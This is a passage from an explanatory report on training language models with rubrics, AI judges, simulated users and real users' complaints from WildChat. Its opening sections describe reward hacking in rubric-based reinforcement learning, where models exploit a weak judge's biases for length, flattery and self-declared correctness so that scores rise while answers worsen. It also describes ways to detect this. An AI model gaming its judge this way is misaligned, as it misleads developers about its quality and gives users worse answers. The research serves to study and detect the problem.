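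Some of the HealthBench gains may not be real, because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing. A model that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes in training would also score higher on the test. The GPQA result doesn't have this problem, since multiple-choice questions have right answers, but the gain there was much smaller.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

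In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI group that includes several of the same researchers tested how serious this problem is (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini again, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies. On medical questions, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and the stronger one on 92%.

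With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's scores levelled off. Of the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied, Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

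The most common mistake, at 33% of cases, was giving credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, which is the mistake that helped Answer A above. Judges also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

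A better judge reduces these errors, but it can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge to those the same model gave before rubric training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

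The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and under 9% penalised faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be padded, misleading or subtly wrong. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they ran each experiment only once, on fairly small models. But Gunjal and colleagues had run into the same difficulty. Removing the criteria about pitfalls from their rubrics made no difference to the result, and they suspected that a model has trouble writing good ones because it would have to predict which mistakes matter.

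This resembles the case for users as a source of discoveries, since a rubric covers only the faults its writer thought of. But here the panel found the fault without users, once the researchers took away the list. A developer can run the same check during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes doing so every 20 steps, with the training judge and a stronger judge scoring the same answers. The stronger judge may be biased too, but a constant bias can't make one score fall while the other rises, so a widening gap is a useful warning sign.

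Researchers are also trying to update the rubrics as the model changes. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while trying to preserve what the original rubric required. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agent writes the rubrics, and the model in training later takes over that role. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) has the model judge its own answers, which lowers the cost, although its experiments cover only HealthBench. These methods need less and less from people, but they make it more likely that the model and its judge share blind spots.

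### Preferences from an AI judge

A developer can also skip the detailed rubric and ask an AI judge which answer is better. The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 to make a model less harmful using AI feedback. The judge applied the same short set of general principles to every task, and Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards back to this method. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey by Chen, Han and colleagues, describes a later move from such broad principles towards criteria for individual tasks, each narrow enough for a judge to answer yes or no.

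Laboratories that publish their models' weights now routinely use AI judges. DeepSeek, as described above, had one of its models label the 66,000 pairs behind R1's helpfulness reward. The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further with its open-weight model Kimi K2. It reports that on tasks such as writing a research report, the model acted as its own critic and scored its answers against rubrics. Kimi K2 was also trained on tasks with checkable answers.

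According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a blog post that quotes Moonshot's technical report, Moonshot first used a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets to train K2 as a critic. At least some of that data probably records people's choices, so human preferences still enter the process, but only once, at the start. After that, K2 can judge as many answers as Moonshot has the computing power for. The post argues that rough categories are enough for judging answers, as long as they are consistent and hard to game, and that nobody has to define good writing in full.

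The weakness of an AI judge is that its errors become part of the training signal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Noise averages out over many answers, but bias doesn't, so training can raise $J$ by raising $B$. The known biases include a weakness for long answers, for flattery and for answers that declare themselves correct. A second judge helps only if its biases are different. If a model and its judge share a false belief about, say, a drug interaction, no amount of training against that judge will correct it, whereas a pharmacist using the product might notice it on the first day. So might a pharmacist whom the developer pays.

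AI judges are also poor at guessing how a conversation felt to the person having it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people's ratings of customer-service conversations they had just had with an AI agent to GPT-5.1's ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%. Its ratings were also much higher than people's on whether they would use the agent again, but slightly lower on whether the agent had completed the task. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that AI judges also miss improvements made in response to users' complaints.

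### Training a stand-in for the user

Rubrics and AI judges usually score one answer at a time, but much of what users contribute comes later in a conversation, when they clarify, object or give up. A *user simulator* is a model that plays the user's part, so that an assistant can practise whole conversations. The simplest kind is an existing chatbot told to act as a customer with a particular goal. Moonshot used simulated users like this to produce examples of K2 using tools, then filtered the examples with an AI judge.

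The other way is to train the simulator on records of real conversations. An assistant learns to predict the assistant's next message, and a simulator learns to predict the user's. If $c_t$ is the conversation so far and $u_{t+1}$ is what the person wrote next, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(u_{t+1} \mid c_t)$$

over many conversations. This teaches the simulator how people write but gives the assistant no score, since users often don't state their opinion of an answer.

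In October 2026, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues at Google and Georgia Tech published *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, which describes a way to make the simulator supply the score too. They began with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between real people and ChatGPT, and kept 135,901 after removing toxic, non-English and repetitive material. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each one and wrote down, for every turn after the first, what the user might have been thinking. These notes include a rating of the assistant's last answer from 1 to 5, whether that answer followed the instructions, and whether the user's reaction was criticism, praise or neither. Gemini labelled 14% of the reactions as criticism and only 1% as praise. The simulator learned to write such a note before writing the user's next message.

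The ratings are Gemini's guesses about past users. Naous and colleagues tested the simulators by comparing their ratings with those that users themselves had given the assistant in 909 other conversations, about maths tutoring and writing documents. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.38 to 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Untrained models of the same sizes, prompted to act as users, reached 0.24 to 0.34. The improvement was clear for the two smaller simulators, but for the largest it could have been chance. A correlation of 0.4 is far too weak to replace asking users, though individual users' ratings are noisy as well.

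The researchers then trained a small assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, against the smallest simulator. Gemini summarised what the user had wanted in each of 100,000 further WildChat conversations. The assistant received the real opening message, the simulator continued the conversation towards that goal, and the average rating over all turns became the reward for GRPO. Comparison runs used a simulator without notes, an ordinary model prompted to act as a user, or a separate AI judge to provide the ratings. The researchers tested the assistants on 1,024 tasks, with Gemini marking each response against a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements.

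| Simulator used in training | Source of ratings | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 28.8% |
| Prompted model | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted model | Simulator | 40.5% |
| Trained on logs, without notes | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Trained on logs, with notes | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Trained on logs, with notes | Simulator | 41.4% |

Practising against simulated users helped a great deal, but how realistic they were mattered much less. The crudest setup gained 11.0 points and the best gained 12.7. That 1.7-point difference is only modestly larger than the variation between repeated tests of the same assistant, which had a standard deviation of up to about one point. The clearer advantage came from doing without a separate judge, which cut the computation by more than half.

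Even the crudest run used tasks and opening messages from real users, and the experiment varied only the judgments. The results may therefore mean that an assistant can improve at conversation without learning from real people's reactions, but they don't show that it can improve without real users' tasks. The test may also miss the benefit of realism, because it checks a single response against a list of requirements, and a realistic simulator should help most with the later turns of a conversation. No live users took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a difference between these assistants.

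### How far simulated users are from real ones

Zhou and colleagues made the most direct comparison of simulated and real users, using a test of customer-service agents called τ-bench. An AI model normally plays the customer, who might want to change a flight or return a purchase. The researchers recruited 451 adults to play the customer instead, then ran 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding as much as 77.8% of the time.

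The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. They gave all their details at once, stayed polite and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. A real customer might start by asking for help with a return and giving a first name, while a simulator would give a full name, email address, order number and the date. The figures for GPT-4o, one of the simulators, are typical.

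| Share of the customer's messages that are | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. On 50 tasks, prompting a model with the study's findings about how real customers behave made some habits more human and others less so, and the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

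*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun et al., 2026) compared simulations with 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of use. The simulated users lacked the friction that real users bring, which could make tests too optimistic. *AutoSim* (2026) studied people searching for information through conversation. A simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for a real one, and its queries almost never found the same passages as the real searcher's. A classifier given one real and one simulated message could tell which was which about 88% of the time. Several kinds of prompting made them only slightly harder to tell apart.

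*AutoSim* reports that changing the model's weights did close the gap. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who found that four models specially trained to imitate people scored no better than ordinary chatbots and often worse. One sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. But Zhou and colleagues think the four models had trouble following the instructions for a complicated role, which may explain some of their low scores. The simulators of Naous and colleagues came much closer to real users than prompted models did, on conversations from the same collection they were trained on. Simulators probably work best on conversations similar to those in their training data. Zhou and colleagues did not train a simulator on other people's customer-service conversations, so how much that would help is still unknown.

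The people in the τ-bench study were also role-playing, with no flight to catch or money to lose, so real customers may differ from simulators by even more. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successes, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. The check compares the final state of a database with the expected one, so it can reject a valid solution or pass a conversation that frustrated the customer. People can be wrong too, since a customer may be happy with an agent that broke the airline's rules in their favour.

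Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. They recruited a few hundred paid participants through the website Prolific to act as customers, so they didn't need a released product to find that a simulator makes tasks too easy for an agent.

### New uses, taste and private context

A simulator trained on logs still depends on past users. Once their conversations exist, a developer can train any number of new assistants on them without waiting for new users. Because WildChat is public, the developer doesn't need a product of its own. A company can also replay old requests to a new model to look for faults.

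The logs go out of date. WildChat records people talking to ChatGPT, and Naous and colleagues cut off each training conversation at 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words. People now give agents tasks that run for hours, and they may behave differently when they do. Naous and colleagues cite an analysis of real sessions with AI coding agents in which users corrected or interrupted the output 44% of the time. Gemini detected criticism in only 14% of the WildChat turns. The two figures measure different things, so part of the gap may come from definitions, but a simulator trained on WildChat would probably be too patient with a coding agent. When a new kind of product appears, somebody has to use it before anyone can record how people react. The company's staff or hired testers can be the first users, but how well they represent the public depends on how unusual their habits are.

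Taste is also difficult, because a rubric or judge rewards one idea of a good answer, while real readers disagree about length, tone and detail. The rubric training that Mahmoud and colleagues studied had its worst effect on conciseness, which is largely a matter of taste. Training a separate judge for each group of readers would help only if the developer already knew the groups and their preferences. For a general model, it may be more practical to follow the preferences each person states.

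Private context is the part of a request that only the user knows, such as who will read a report or what the client disliked last time. No rubric, judge or log contains it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant to ask for it without any real users. The researchers broke a detailed description of an image into separate details and hid some of them, and a model rewrote the rest as an ordinary, vague request. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what it asked. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that ended up in its final version. For example, if the hidden details were a red car, a cat on the left and evening light, recovering the first two earned 2/3. Some of the simulated users ran out of patience, so the assistant had to ask its most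 useful questions first.

The researchers then tested the assistant in a preregistered study with 76 real people and 456 sessions. It helped people match a reference image significantly better than the untrained version did, with fewer questions and in less time. This is better evidence than a simulator's score because the improvement carried over to people who wrote their own requests and decided when to stop. The test was narrow, though, because participants had a target image to match, whereas someone who wants a poster for a school play may not know what they like until they see it. When people do know what they want, the assistant can get the missing information during the conversation, so the developer doesn't have to collect it beforehand.

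## Training experiments on real users' conversations

When an answer disappoints someone, their next message often explains why. Researchers use rubrics and simulators to try to predict that message, but they can also train on real ones, because a few large collections of conversations are public. They mostly use WildChat, whose operators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share the conversations. Each record contains a request, an answer and, if the person continued, a reply. A researcher can therefore train one model with the replies and another without them, keep everything else the same, and measure the difference the replies make.

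### How much feedback people leave

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the messages that people sent in WildChat. It classed 26.5% as new attempts at the same task that included feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. New requests made up 40.4%, and most of the rest were the first message in a conversation. After the fifth turn, feedback made up 83% of messages.

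This definition of feedback is broad. In one example, someone asked what wearing a hood signified in a fictional world and then asked how the world's social classes saw it. The second question shows what interested them, but it doesn't mean the first answer was bad. Other counts vary widely. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages, while the model that Naous and colleagues used marked only 14% of reactions as criticism. Feedback is plentiful by any of these counts, but developers have to decide what qualifies as feedback before they can train on it.

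### Rewriting the answers that people complained about

Jin and colleagues had a model revise its own answers using users' replies. For example, if a user asked for a 2,000-word essay, got a shorter one and replied that they had said 2,000 words or more, the model was given its essay and the reply and told to revise the essay. This produces a pair of answers, with the revision treated as the better one, without anyone ranking them.

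They trained on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. InstructGPT's training compared two answers by the scores that a reward model gave them. DPO instead scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began. For a conversation $x$, a rewrite $y^+$ and an original answer $y^-$, it maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x,p)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x,p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x,p)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x,p)}\right)$$

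where $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ sets how sharply training separates the two answers. The extra term $p$ is a *persona*, a summary of up to five points about how this person likes the assistant to respond, which a model writes from their past messages. For someone who keeps asking for statistics, the persona would mention that.

Many requests get no follow-up from the user, so a second method used only the persona. The model wrote 64 answers to a request, an existing reward model scored them with the persona as part of its input, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

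Each method had a control that left out the user's reaction. In the first control, the model wrote a new answer without seeing the old one or the user's reply. In the second, the reward model scored the answers without the persona. All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues held back conversations from 100 WildChat users for the main test. OpenAI's o3 read each user's persona and chose between the trained model's answer and ChatGPT's original one. The table shows how often the trained model won, along with its scores on two standard tests that don't take the individual user into account.

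| Training | Wins against ChatGPT, judged for that user | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites, without the user's reply | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites, with the user's reply | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model, without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model, with the persona | 51.3% | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Rewriting raised the win rate by 19.5 points when the model saw the user's reply and by 13.8 when it didn't, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on the reply. The persona added 3.4 points to the second method. On the standard tests, replies and personas added about a point at most. Users' reactions mainly helped the model suit the users who wrote them.

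This fits how much users' preferences vary. According to the model's summaries of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred long, thorough answers and 36% preferred short ones. No single default answer length can please both groups, and a test that ignores who is asking can't reward a model for telling the two groups apart.

The replies also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original and dropped pairs that looked low in quality. Training on rewrites gained 23.4 points on the WildChat test with this filter and only 2.5 without it. Much of the gain therefore depended on the reward model, even though the method was supposed to learn from what users wrote.

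The experiment probably understated how useful users' replies are. Jin and colleagues avoided training Llama on ChatGPT's writing, so they kept the users' messages and replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones written by Llama. The training pairs therefore matched complaints about ChatGPT's answers with Llama's answers. A complaint that an essay was too short, for example, would be wrong if Llama's essay was already long enough. A company with its own product wouldn't have this problem, because its users react to its own model.

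Variety among the users also mattered, since training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10. A handful of testers would therefore be a poor substitute for the public, though a thousand paid testers might do as well. The study's human evaluation can't settle that question, because its ten participants didn't compare the two trained models with the controls. They compared them with the untrained Llama, and preferred the trained models 73% and 74% of the time.

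### A reasoning gain without real users

Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, with accuracy on GPQA, the science test, rising from 26.3% to 33.1%. No users took part, so these gains are not evidence that users' feedback makes models better at reasoning.

The researchers found no public record of people working through hard problems with a model, so they simulated one. They took 10,000 faulty solutions from PRM800K, a set of maths solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. A program turned the first wrong step in each solution into a message from an imaginary user, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." The researchers had the model revise its solution and trained it on the result.

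The comments came from annotators who could follow the mathematics line by line. People often ask an assistant for help with a problem because they can't do that. For this experiment, Jin and colleagues also ran no control in which the model revised its solutions without the comments, so the 5.3 points may come partly from rewriting. The result still shows that a model can learn from being told where an error is, without being told the answer. Developers can get this information from annotators or, for many problems, from a program.

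### Learning from a reply, word by word

Rewriting an answer takes extra computation and may change parts that nobody objected to. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning directly from the user's reply. A model can often identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the user's complaint, and the method relies on this.

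The method runs the model twice over the same answer. The first time, the model sees only the conversation $x$ up to that answer. The second time, it also sees the user's next message $o$, with an instruction to use it as a guide. For each token $y_i$ in the answer, the training signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. If reading the complaint makes a token less probable, $A_i$ is negative and training makes the model less likely to write it in future.

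In one of the paper's examples, someone asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the person complains that they had said yes or no only. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gave the comma after "yes" a probability of 0.5 before reading the complaint and 0.05 after. The signal for the comma is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3. If the probability of "yes" goes from 0.60 to 0.66, its signal is +0.1. Training then discourages the extra words and leaves the correct answer alone, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply.

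The signal also stays close to zero when the next message is unrelated, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email. This is useful because many messages in the logs are new requests, and a developer doesn't have to filter them all out first.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also work out what the method optimises under idealised assumptions. They assume that people choose replies according to how much they value the exchange, and that a model reading a reply revises its probabilities as a perfect reasoner would. The log-ratio for a whole answer, averaged over the possible replies, then equals

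$$r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the unstated value that the user puts on the answer and $Z$ is a normalising term. In other words, training pushes the model towards what that user wanted. Some users want help getting round the model's safeguards, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself tell their messages from well-meant ones.

The main experiment trained four small models on 14,000 conversations, containing about 50,000 replies, from WildFeedback. This dataset is a selection of about 3% of WildChat that favours conversations in which people expressed dissatisfaction or asked for revisions.

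| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, supervised | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, preference-trained | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

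Most scores rose, but usually only slightly. The largest gains were on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which AI judges mark. No model gained more than 1.3 points on either of the other two tests, IFEval (following instructions) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge), which programs can mark. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model also got slightly worse at maths and coding.

Selecting the conversations helped. When Kleine Buening and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat of the same size, its AlpacaEval gain was 1.4 points rather than 2.6, and its maths and coding score ended 0.6 below where it began. The random sample gave about half of the AlpacaEval gain, whereas Jin and colleagues, on a different test, kept only about a tenth of their gain without the filter.

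The gains didn't simply come from copying the logged answers. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because older and weaker models had written some of them. So the users' replies contained useful information that the answers lacked. But no run replaced those replies with complaints from an AI critic or a paid tester, so real users may not be necessary. The study used simulated users to test adaptation to an individual's tastes.

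### Noise or signal?

Liu and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in July 2025. They tested whether using the content of a complaint improves training more than just knowing that a user complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests from the logs, then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate those answers, using 20,000 conversations per run. In one version GPT-4o-mini answered random requests, in another it answered requests whose original answers had drawn a complaint, and in a third it also received the complaint.

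They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are more complex and about five times as long on average. The table shows the results for training on WildChat. GPT-4 graded the answers. Higher scores are better, but scores on the two tests are not comparable.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
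|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Logged answers, marked as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on answers that used the complaint gave the best results on the short questions of MT-Bench, but on the long questions of WildBench it did much worse than training on answers to random requests. Conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, gave similar results, except that Mistral gained nothing from them on MT-Bench. Across both sources, using the complaints beat answering random requests in three of four cases on MT-Bench and in none of four on WildBench. Most of the improvement came from learning to imitate a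 stronger model, and answers to random requests were enough for that.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's questions already state clearly what the person wants. Training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely. Liu and colleagues also didn't separate complaints that apply to everybody from those that apply to one person. The models learned to give the corrected answer to the original request, so if one person complained that a pasta recipe wasn't vegan, the models learned to answer requests for pasta with a vegan recipe. This would also make them follow clear instructions less closely.

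They also had trouble finding the complaints. They used GPT-4o-mini to flag messages containing feedback, but on conversations they had labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any, and it missed almost two-thirds of the messages that did. A good part of the training data for the "complaint" runs therefore probably contained no complaints.

### Judges that miss the correction

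Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the complaints were useful but that the evaluation hid this. In their revision experiment, the AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could read the user's complaint when judging whether a revision fixed the fault, but not when judging whether the revision made with the complaint was better than the one made without it.

They used 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after removing those about only one person's preferences. Because it is hard to tell whether an answer to a real complaint is right, they also planted errors in 500 good answers to hard questions in fields such as programming and mathematics. For example, they shortened a database command that deletes inactive accounts so that it deleted every account. They made four corrupted versions of each answer, and a model wrote the complaints. The last column of the table includes only cases where the revision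 made with the complaint fixed the error and the other revision didn't, so a good judge should always pick the first.

| Faults and reviser | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge picked the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
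| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |

The judge often preferred the answer that was still wrong, apparently because it was better written. Revisions made without a complaint tended to improve the style, while those made with one were more likely to change the content. Gemini 3 Flash was also worse at recognising corrections to errors it couldn't find unaided. As the judge, it picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the fault on its own and 72% when it had needed the complaint.

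If this holds generally, it is a serious problem for replacing users with AI judges, which would tend to reward improvements the model could already make and undervalue those that only a person had pointed out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues go further and speculate that users' feedback contains information that models can't learn from each other or from themselves.

The evidence is weaker on real complaints than on planted errors because the judge also decided which faults counted as fixed, and its agreement with human annotators was good on planted errors (0.81) but weak on real complaints (0.24). Some answers to real complaints that it counted as fixed may not have been, or the user may have been wrong, and in either case preferring the other revision would be reasonable. The 34% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often judges go wrong. The 55% figure is more trustworthy, and it still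 means that the judge failed to prefer the corrected answer in almost half of 205 clear cases. However, Gemini 3 Flash planted the errors that it later had to fix, which may have made them easier for it to find.

### How far the disagreement goes

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps a model repair the answer that prompted it, while Liu and colleagues tested whether training on complaints makes a model better at other people's questions. A model can repair its answer without getting better at other questions, since correcting one database command doesn't teach it to check the next one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their finding to carry over to training but didn't test this.

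They had also removed the complaints that applied to only one person, which were more than half of the total, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on everything their detector found. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between the two results.

Biased judges explain some of the training results. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare answers that used the complaint with answers that didn't. On WildChat, the answers that used it won 9% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, because it lacked the information needed to credit them for providing what the person wanted. They won 44% of the time, still less than half, when it was also given the complaint. A general failure to credit corrections can't easily explain the pattern of training results, though, because the same GPT-4 judge gave models trained on complaints higher scores on the short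 questions and lower scores on the long ones.

The evidence from these training experiments suggests that training on users' replies helps a model a lot with satisfying the person who wrote them and a little with answering everyone else. A better test would train on complaints that apply to everybody, then have programs or human experts grade the model's answers to new questions. The IFEval and MMLU-Pro results of Kleine Buening and colleagues come closest to this test, and the gains there were small.

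### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

Better models can find more of their own faults, so feedback tends to help them less. Real complaints raised the fix rate by 27 points for Qwen3-8B and by 19 for the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash. On planted errors, complaints raised it by 32 and 9 points, respectively. In the study by Kleine Buening and colleagues, Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, while Qwen3-8B gained 2.6.

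For the faults that each model couldn't fix alone, the stronger model depended on users no less than the weaker one. Without the user's complaint, Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, left 30% of the real faults unfixed, and the complaint let it fix 63% of those. Qwen3-8B left 74% unfixed, and the complaint let it fix 36% of those. Complaints that supply private context should stay useful however good the model gets.

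Two models with such different origins can't establish a trend, and a third didn't fit the pattern. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fixed 49% of planted errors unaided, about the same as Qwen3-8B, but the complaint raised its rate by only 6 points. Some models may just be worse at using feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues think their method works best when a model can interpret the reply reliably, so larger models could learn more from each complaint while needing fewer.

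More detailed complaints also help more. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, fix rates for planted errors rose by 9 to 32 points when the model was told how to fix the error, by 6 to 17 when it was told what the problem was, and by 3 to 10 when it was told only that something was wrong. Even people's shortest and laziest complaints are therefore useful, though much less so than corrections.

### Deciding which reactions to learn from

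Developers trained chatbots on data from their users before ChatGPT existed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) cites a 2019 system that extracted new training examples from its own conversations. Meta later put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on the public web and trained on users' ratings and comments. The chat app Chai rewarded its models for signs of user engagement. These systems are much weaker than today's assistants, so they are mainly of historical interest.

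More recent work focuses on sorting users' reactions. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) deals with messages that mix several kinds of feedback, such as one that corrects a fact, asks for a comparison with cooking, and requests an unrelated poem. A model splits the message into parts and judges, for each part, whether every fully correct answer to the original request would need it. The factual correction passes this test, so it changes the trained model's default behaviour. The cooking comparison doesn't, so a second component learns when that kind of refinement is appropriate. The poem request leads to no update. This method directly addresses the vegan pasta problem, and the paper reports strong results on two test sets, one of which uses simulated feedback.

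Politeness is harder to deal with. Kongsilp trained very small models each night on attempts that simulated users appeared to have liked. An early version of the program that judged these reactions classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A later version still mistook polite ways of giving up for success, and three of the five training runs that used it collapsed after the first night. In customer-service tasks, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking, and 80% of the training data was failed attempts that they had thanked the agent for.

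These users were artificial, but real users pose the same difficulty because their reactions can only reflect what they know. A user can tell at once that an essay is too short, but may not notice for months, if ever, that the advice on a tax form was wrong. Users' immediate reactions are therefore least informative where checking takes the most expertise, which is also where a developer would most like help.

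People also react to answers without writing anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study clicks, copies and skips. Users don't necessarily dislike an answer they don't copy, and some answers attract reactions whatever their quality. A block of code, for example, presumably gets copied more often than advice about a friendship. Wang and colleagues correct for both problems statistically and report more accurate reward models. Chang and colleagues trained eight models on a reward model's preferences and found that adding mouse and eye movements to the reward model nearly tripled the improvement in answer quality. The movements came from 59 paid workers, so a developer may be able to collect at least this signal without a released product.

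### What public logs cannot show

All of the training on real users' replies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The one much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, only revised answers. Companies train far larger models and prepare them far more before any user sees them. Nobody has published a comparison at that scale of training with and without users' replies.

The age of the logs is a problem here too. Most of the answers people reacted to in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so many of the complaints concern faults that newer models no longer have. Liu and colleagues note that logs for newer models are hard to get. Experiments on old logs could understate the value of user feedback, because a company that trains on reactions to its latest model learns about the faults that model still has. The people in WildChat also chose a free service that published their conversations,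 so they probably seldom used it for confidential work, where private context matters most.

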